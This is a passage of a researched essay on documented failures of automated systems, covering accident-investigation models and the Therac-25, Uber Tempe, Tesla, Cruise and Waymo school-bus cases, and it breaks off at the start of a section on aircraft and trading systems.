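# Lessons from documented failures of AI systems in narrow domains

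## Narrow domains, failures and how a cause is named

Many automated systems do a single bounded job, such as steering taxis through a mapped part of a city, monitoring hospital records for signs of sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection), placing share orders or checking benefit claims. Most do it well most of the time. Some have also killed people, lost a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, or led a government to accuse thousands of innocent families of fraud. Accident boards, courts, public inquiries and researchers have examined many of these cases in detail, and their findings are some of the best evidence available on how automation fails once people rely on it.

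Several of these systems follow rules that a programmer wrote and learn nothing from data, so most people today would not call them AI. Their failures are still instructive, because investigators often traced the harm to what people had asked the system to do, to the safeguards around it, or to how an organisation handled the first complaints. A learned model used in the same role can fail in the same way.

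### What "known to work" means

A domain is narrow, or restricted, when someone has specified the task, the inputs and the operating conditions in advance. For example, the makers of a self-driving car list the roads, weather and speeds the car is designed for, and call this its operational design domain.

When people say that a system in such a domain works, they usually mean that its average results are good on the specified task, over the cases somebody tested. A model that learned from a hospital's records may do better in that hospital's own tests than it would elsewhere, so researchers ask for external validation, a test on data from places that had no part in building the system. Even a short list of accidents doesn't give a failure rate without a measure of exposure, meaning the miles driven, patients screened or decisions made. A system can also have good average results and still,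 in rare cases, fail fatally.

Failures in narrow domains leave more to investigate than failures in harder ones, because the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain them. When a system fails at a task that nobody knows how to do well, the difficulty is enough to explain the failure. When a machine has treated hundreds of patients correctly and then burns one, there must be some further reason. Difficulty can still contribute, since narrow tasks also have rare hard cases.

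Some failures happen because a component breaks. A sensor sticks or a wire comes loose, and engineers respond with better parts and spares. Other failures happen when the system meets conditions outside its specification, as when a camera system designed for clear days runs into fog. No component is faulty in that case, but Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that "correct" only means correct under assumed conditions, so the system's reliability depends on which conditions the designers considered. Engineers use verification to confirm that they built the system to its specification, and validation to confirm that the specification describes the right system.

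A cause is hard to name when harm occurs under ordinary conditions and every part of the system meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that helped to allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though no component was faulty.

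Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a pioneer of system safety, thinks such cases are the norm for software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back at a series of radiation accidents, Leveson (2017) writes that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, not from mistakes in the code. She is generalising from a large number of accident reports over thirty years, not from a count. She concludes from them that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, a principle that Dobbe (2022) applies to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. A perfectly reliable system can do the wrong thing every time, and one that often fails can still be safe if it always fails into a harmless state.

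### Incidents, causes and hindsight

An incident is an event in which an automated system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether near misses count as incidents depends on the definition. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, cite an international standard for workplace safety under which an incident is anything that could or does injure someone, while "accident" covers only events in which someone was harmed. Laws on AI use still other definitions. Two organisations can therefore watch the same system for a year and honestly report different numbers of incidents.

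An accident board such as the US National Transportation Safety Board ends an investigation by formally naming a probable cause and listing contributing factors, which are conditions that made the failure more likely or worse. Deciding which is which takes judgement, and the decision matters because the probable cause is what most people will hear about. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors.

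A root cause is the underlying condition whose removal would stop an accident from happening again. The term can mislead because it suggests that each accident has only one. Wong and Pawlicki call the pull towards one tidy cause "root cause seduction", and report that hospital teams have often ended their analysis at a human error without asking what led to it. To prevent this, the US Department of Veterans Affairs now gives its analysts the rule that each human error has a preceding cause. That cause is frequently sociotechnical, meaning that it lies in how people, organisations and technology interact rather than in one component.

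Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how far one could have foreseen an event that has already happened, makes all of this harder. An investigator knows which of the operator's hundred signals turned out to matter, but the operator did not know this at the time. As Dobbe describes it, investigators then focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what it was logical to do at the time. The practical remedy is to reconstruct what the operator could see and had been told before judging what the operator did.

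### What each accident model makes an investigator look for

An accident model is a general idea of how accidents happen. Investigators may not think much about theirs, but it shapes the questions they ask and therefore what they find. The models spread between industries because accidents in different industries happen in similar ways. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which draws on investigations from several industries, reports similar causes behind very different events.

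The oldest model treats an accident as a chain of events. Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on workplace safety, drew it in the 1930s as five falling dominoes: a worker's social background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. In his model, removing any domino before the injury prevents it. An investigator using this model builds a timeline and looks for the step to remove. This is quick and produces fixes, but the events closest to the harm are the easiest to see, and the closest is very often a person's action, such as pressing a button.

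In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason proposed a model of layered defences, better known as the Swiss cheese model. Several barriers, such as training, checklists and alarms, stand between a hazard and a victim. Every barrier has holes, and harm gets through when they line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts at the front line. Others are latent conditions, such as a design flaw or a shortage of staff, which can go unnoticed for years. Reason wanted investigators to study the conditions people work under, which is the system approach, instead of blaming individuals, which he called the person approach, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Human error* (2015), a US health agency's summary of his work. An investigator using his model therefore asks why each barrier failed and traces the causes back to management.

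Kroll and colleagues object to the usual assumption, found for example in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, that the holes open and close at random. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose two people check every treatment plan and each misses one error in a hundred. If their lapses are independent, both miss the same error once in 10,000 times. Now suppose all their lapses fall on the busiest tenth of days, when each misses one error in ten. Each still misses one error in a hundred overall, but both now miss the same error once in 1,000 times, ten times as often. Adding a third checker in the same busy clinic would help much less than if lapses were independent. Wong and Pawlicki add that when a backup catches an error, people rarely notice that the first barrier failed, so that barrier keeps decaying.

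The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that kind of decay in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back, the damage seemed a little more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An investigator who takes it seriously asks what the organisation had come to accept as normal. This is the least comfortable question to ask, because such a failure can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

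Charles Perrow, another sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described systems with two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that where a system has both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one however hard people try to prevent it, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. An investigator who follows Perrow asks whether the design allowed the accident all along, and whether people should run such a system at all.

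The theory is attractive but hard to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so an analyst can always classify a plant to fit the theory after it has exploded. The theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen, so thirty years without one are no evidence against it.

The best-known reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found very good safety records even though the work is both complex and tightly coupled. They attributed this to constant training, staff who report their own mistakes, and authority that passes in an emergency to whoever knows most. Places like these became known as high-reliability organisations. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which Leveson describes, offers similar evidence. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every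 three years on average. In the 54 years after the programme began it lost none that the programme covered, where the old rate would have meant about eighteen. Submarines changed in other ways over that time, but it's hard to conclude from those figures that management makes no difference.

The reply also has a weakness, because the researchers chose organisations that had done well. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with US nuclear weapons during the Cold War, shows how hard the disagreement is to settle. Readers can support either side from the same record, since no weapon ever went off by accident but there were many close calls. Sagan's own view was closer to Perrow's. Perrow's two properties are probably more useful as things to look for in a design than as a forecast.

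Leveson's own model, which she published in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators constrain companies, companies constrain operators, operators and software constrain the machine, and information about what is really happening has to travel back up. Wong and Pawlicki list four things that whoever or whatever is in control at each level needs:

- a goal that includes the safety limits
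- the power to change the state of the system
- an accurate model of the system
- feedback on the state it is in

An investigator draws the whole structure and checks which of the four was missing at each level. The method applies even when nothing has broken. It focuses on the hazard, which Leveson defines as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Studies in hospitals have found that her method identifies more causal factors than root cause analysis does. However, finding more factors does not necessarily reduce accidents, and practitioners have found the control diagrams hard to draw.

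### What automation leaves to people

Most of these models include a human supervisor, as a barrier or a controller. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of how good a barrier that person is, chiefly with industrial process plants in mind.

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use, so an expert may lose that expertise after years of watching a screen. It also needs a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get this feel, but someone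 who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual because it happens when something has gone wrong.

Watching an automated system is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person could, the person can't check its decisions as they happen. Later researchers named two of the results. Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention when a system is usually right, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own evidence.

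Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She warned that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She suggested hands-on control during every shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously. She based her argument on other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own. Her argument doesn't imply that people are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her reasoning to safety engineers who try to eliminate variation in how people work, even though few of their procedures would function without it.

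### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of the overdose or its complications. The machine's software followed fixed rules. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so what is known about how AECL worked internally is incomplete.

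The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a beam of electrons until it was weak enough to treat tissue near the surface. In X-ray mode, a beam with about a hundred times the current struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose in less than a second.

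That happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other fields and started the beam, all quickly because she had done it many times. Meanwhile, the program was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. A coding error made it check for edits only during the first part of that delay, so it missed her correction. Another part of the program registered the correction and set the turntable for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the program didn't check that the two matched.

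The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam was so strong that it had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. The operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam struck again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. Three weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient at Tyler. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised the edit with the operator until he was fast enough to produce the message at will, which AECL's engineers had failed to do because they typed too slowly.

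Telling the story as a chain of events suggests that the cure is to correct the code, but Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug." In January 1987, a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient because of an unrelated error. A counter that could hold numbers only up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a set-up routine, and on that pass the program skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press a button at that instant.

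The layers of defence are more revealing. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that killed the patients at Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses on his Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began using it. After the news from Tyler, he worked out that the students' clumsy editing triggered the bug and that independent protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the older software but did not duplicate all the hardware interlocks, relying on the computer to do their job. The older machines' good record was no evidence about the code, because their hardware had been masking its errors. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, yet gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> without justification.

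Clinical experience was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first accident. If the risk had been one in 500 for each patient, there would still have been about a 37% chance of treating 500 patients without an accident. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk was probably rising, because the error appeared only when the operator worked quickly, and the operator was getting faster.

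When the operator pressed the key, she was used to the machine stopping for trivial reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported about forty dose-rate malfunctions on some days. None of these had hurt anyone, and everybody had stopped finding them strange, much as Vaughan would have predicted. Her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. Because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day, she could check the machine only against its own readings, like the supervisor Bainbridge describes.

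Perrow's theory fits less well. The program was clearly a case of interactive complexity, since it ran several tasks at once on shared memory and their timing produced effects that nobody had foreseen. But the accident was hardly inevitable, because an ordinary interlock prevented it on the Therac-20.

Leveson's control model also covers the handling of accident reports, which AECL did badly. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault, blamed a small switch, and announced that its modification had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Canada's regulator asked for an independent check on the turntable and an end to one-key restarts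 after dose-rate faults. AECL did not install the check, and only cut the permitted restarts from five to three. When staff at Yakima reported a suspicious burn, from the first of two accidents there, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed this, partly because of AECL's earlier claim about the safety improvement. So the hospitals had feedback, but they also had a false model of the machine, which came from the manufacturer. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

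In February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective and asked AECL to tell its customers to stop routine treatment. The agency no longer considered fixing the known bugs sufficient and also wanted a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, in July, included the interlock and a separate circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. Users had also asked for a printed log of the machine's operation to help them diagnose faults, but AECL said there was not enough memory for one. Nobody can now say which errors in the code, if any, caused the first three overdoses.

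## Accident investigations of automated and driver-assisted cars

Automated cars record what their sensors detect and how their software responds, often several times a second. The Therac-25 kept no log from which investigators could determine what had happened. In the United States, a permanent federal agency can examine a car's records after a crash. As a result, a few car accidents are now among the best-understood failures of any automated system.

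### How an accident board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, names a probable cause and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Companies and public bodies with relevant knowledge join an investigation as parties. They hand over data, explain their systems and can submit their own account of what went wrong. The parties to the investigation behind the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) were Volvo, which built the car, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which automated it, and Arizona's transport department. Investigators could hardly have made sense of Uber's logs without Uber's engineers, so they depended on a company with a lot to lose. They checked Uber's data on the car's movements against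 data from Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed, but they had no second source for how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

The board can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set vehicle standards and force recalls, and the states regulate the use of vehicles on their roads.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at 39 mph. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car, according to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. The car was driving itself, within Uber's speed and weather limits, around an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had already mapped and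 its cars had driven about 50,000 times. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Uber's system relied partly on machine learning, but the parts that mattered most that night were rules its engineers had written. The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, and the logs show this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path the software predicted |
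|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
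| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a new object's speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to track her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the traffic lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. The software therefore alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which had her crossing in front of the car.

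The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian had moved too far into the lane for that, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency: a hazard that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back any braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently.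 The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. The car had only 1.2 seconds left, and at the permitted rate of increase, braking needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the faster increase in braking that Uber allowed after the crash. The software would have had to predict her path earlier to avoid her altogether.

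Uber had also switched off a simpler protection, the emergency brake that Volvo builds into this model. The brake's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the braking system had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, ran the same model on a track against a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, and left Volvo's brake on. Like AECL with the hardware interlocks, Uber had switched off an older safeguard before its software could do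 the same job.

Uber also ran a simulation and reported that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Since the engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### What the investigators found at Uber

Uber's software was not designed to expect jaywalkers, although the company knew about the hazard. Its operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

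Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking quicker and removed the second person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had also helped watch the road, and that their presence had reminded the driver what the job was.

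Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless someone had reported a violation. Despite checking so little, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them, which should have suggested a wider problem. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had a clean record and had earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017.

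On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, and 23 of them came in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no such use. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip.

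Uber's self-driving division had over a thousand employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. It lacked what the aviation industry calls a safety management system, which is an ongoing process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Regulators did not make up for this, since Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board, and NHTSA only invited them to submit an assessment of their own safety.

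Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, wanted to know what kinds of cause lay behind all this. He collected 48 public documents on the crash: 18 from the board's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant detail in them, merged the labels into broader patterns and compared these with existing theories of accidents. He ended up with 24 patterns, which he grouped under five sources of risk:

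- structural, meaning the way parts of the system depend on one another, so that a wrong label led to a wrong prediction and then to a useless plan
- organisational, such as a lone operator whom nobody monitored
- technological, such as the limits that engineers had placed on braking
- epistemic, meaning failures to learn, as when frequent encounters with jaywalkers did not lead to better software
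- cultural, such as treating the number of miles driven as a measure of progress

Macrae also used the press reports to suggest why Uber made some of its choices. The company reportedly hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017 it reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later its engineers disabled emergency braking. Pressure to accumulate miles reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator. Near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, could go unreviewed for days, and staff had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe.

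Much of this comes from journalists' sources inside the company, and the board did not confirm it. Macrae calls the framework provisional. He built it from a single accident, so it was bound to fit that accident, and with 24 patterns it would probably fit any other crash too. It is most useful as a list of possible causes to investigate. Its best feature is connecting the causes. If the reports are right, the missing operator and the weak braking both resulted from the hurry to launch a comfortable taxi.

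### Was the operator the cause?

The board based its choice of Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause on a calculation of the time available to brake. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision, just as Herzberg was entering the next lane. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious, because a car with those brakes needs only about 73 feet to stop from that speed, which would leave roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

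In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, an expert witness who writes on human error, accepts almost all of the board's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. The board wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation, so Green asks why it called a predictable lapse the cause and the arrangement that made it predictable only a contributing factor. He suspects that investigators picked the last person who could have acted. But Herzberg's walk into the lane and the software's errors came just as late, and the board did not list the software's errors even as a contributing factor. Green also cites a review of 27 of the board's accident investigations, in 26 of which it named a human as the cause.

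He is right that the board was inconsistent, but he goes too far when he argues that most ordinary drivers would also have hit Herzberg and that where Vasquez was looking therefore made no difference. The evidence on visibility is mixed. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer knew what to look for. In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than the video suggests. Macrae reports that the police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car. That takes about half a second at a normal walking pace, so even late braking might have saved her.

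Green's account of why Vasquez looked away is also incomplete. He argues that nobody could have concentrated through 73 laps of the same route, and experiments on automation complacency support his view of how attention fades. But starting a television show is a choice, and the board called it deliberate. Complacency is also supposed to set in when a system rarely fails, but according to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's cars needed a human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. At that rate, an operator would have had to intervene four to eleven times per lap. Unless this loop was easier than most or most of the interventions were trivial, monotony can't be the whole explanation.

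In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what Green objects to. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. Elish opens with the Tempe crash but draws the idea from older accidents, including Three Mile Island. The operators there misread the situation, partly because no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water there was, and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and that account persisted even after expert reports showed that the causes were more complicated.

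Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could see the road clearly and take over instantly by touching the brake or the wheel. But she lacked a timely warning, a colleague and real supervision. The criminal case fits the description better. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

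The board's recommendations are perhaps the best argument against its headline finding. It made six, addressed to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber, and asked for safety plans, expert review of applications to test, and ways to deal with inattentive operators. In none of them did it treat Vasquez as the problem to solve. The finding is defensible as a statement of who had the last chance to prevent the crash, but it's a poor one-sentence explanation of why Herzberg died.

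### Mountain View and San Francisco

Three months after the Tempe report, the board worded a similar finding quite differently in its report on a Tesla crash. On 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X was driving on Autopilot on a motorway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that uses machine learning to interpret camera images. It controls steering and speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Near an exit, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane into the triangular space between the motorway and the exit ramp, then sped up, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not brake or steer, and he died.

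This time the board listed Autopilot first in its probable cause, saying the system's limitations had caused it to steer the car off course. It then listed Huang's distraction and his overreliance on the system. Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention was a contributing factor. The car measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor proxy for attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The crash was more severe because another car had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier eleven days earlier, and California's highway agency had not repaired it.

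The case also showed that the party system can fail. Tesla published details of the crash during the investigation, and in April 2018 the board removed it as a party. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, whose driving system was based largely on machine learning, braked but hit her too. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out the usual response to a minor crash, pulling over out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. As in Tempe, a wrong classification had triggered a rule that was reasonable in most other situations. The dispute that followed was over what Cruise had told regulators.

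By the next morning, when Cruise staff began to brief officials, they knew that the car had dragged the woman. They planned to play the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody said that the car had dragged her. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learnt of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video.

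A law firm that Cruise hired to review the affair blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive. But in a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. In the first days after the accident, regulators had depended on the company's own summary. The recordings were of little use to officials who did not know what to ask for.

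### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also runs driverless taxis that rely heavily on machine learning. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. During the 2025–26 school year, school bus cameras in Austin recorded Waymo cars failing to do so. The city's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

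NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars. A recall for a software fault usually requires an update rather than a trip to a garage. Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, before it filed the recall.

Eight weeks after that date, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus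 with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The car was already in a safe state when it requested help, and the worker's answer took it out of that state, so a layer of defence made things worse. The worker was in the position Bainbridge described, called in without warning to judge a situation that the car had been following. The preliminary report does not explain what the worker could see, how much time there was to answer, or why the software gave that answer more weight than the flashing lights in front of the car. Updating how the car recognises buses would not prevent a repeat, but requiring it to stay put until the stop arms fold away might, provided it could detect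 the arms reliably.

The board has not yet named a probable cause and has published only a preliminary report, dated 3 March 2026. This is not unusual, since the Tempe report took twenty months. The parties to the investigation are Waymo and the Austin school district. If the board follows its reasoning in Tempe, it could name the worker's answer as the probable cause, because that was the last human act before the violation.

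On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, to establish whether the recall's software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after 17 November 2025. The total is not public, and NHTSA may still conclude that the update was adequate.

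Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This would fit with later improvements having worked. But citations can undercount violations, because someone has to catch the car and issue a penalty. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

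*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo issued further recalls of all 4,488 of its cars for two other faults. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Like the school bus problem, both faults involve a temporary signal that overrides what the road normally allows and that the car has to keep obeying.

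NHTSA said that most of the incidents came after the update. This shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it, because the statement compares counts rather than rates. Suppose that Waymo's cars had passed eight buses in the three school months before an update and twelve in the nine after it. Most of the violations would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had halved. If the cars had also been driving more miles by then, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half. Schools and reporters were also watching more closely after October 2025, which could raise the count with no change in the cars' behaviour.

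The same limit applies to every investigation of a single crash. The Tempe logs show, to tenths of a second, how Uber's software lost track of Herzberg, but one death is weak evidence of how dangerous Uber's testing was. By standard statistics, a single death is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same miles. The accidents that a board investigates are also not a random sample, since investigators reasonably put those involving children first. The NTSB is investigating another Waymo case, from January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a car doing 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had run out from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Two such cases cannot show how Waymo compares with human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus in Austin.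 To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after it, including those they waited for.

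## Investigations of aircraft, air defence and trading systems

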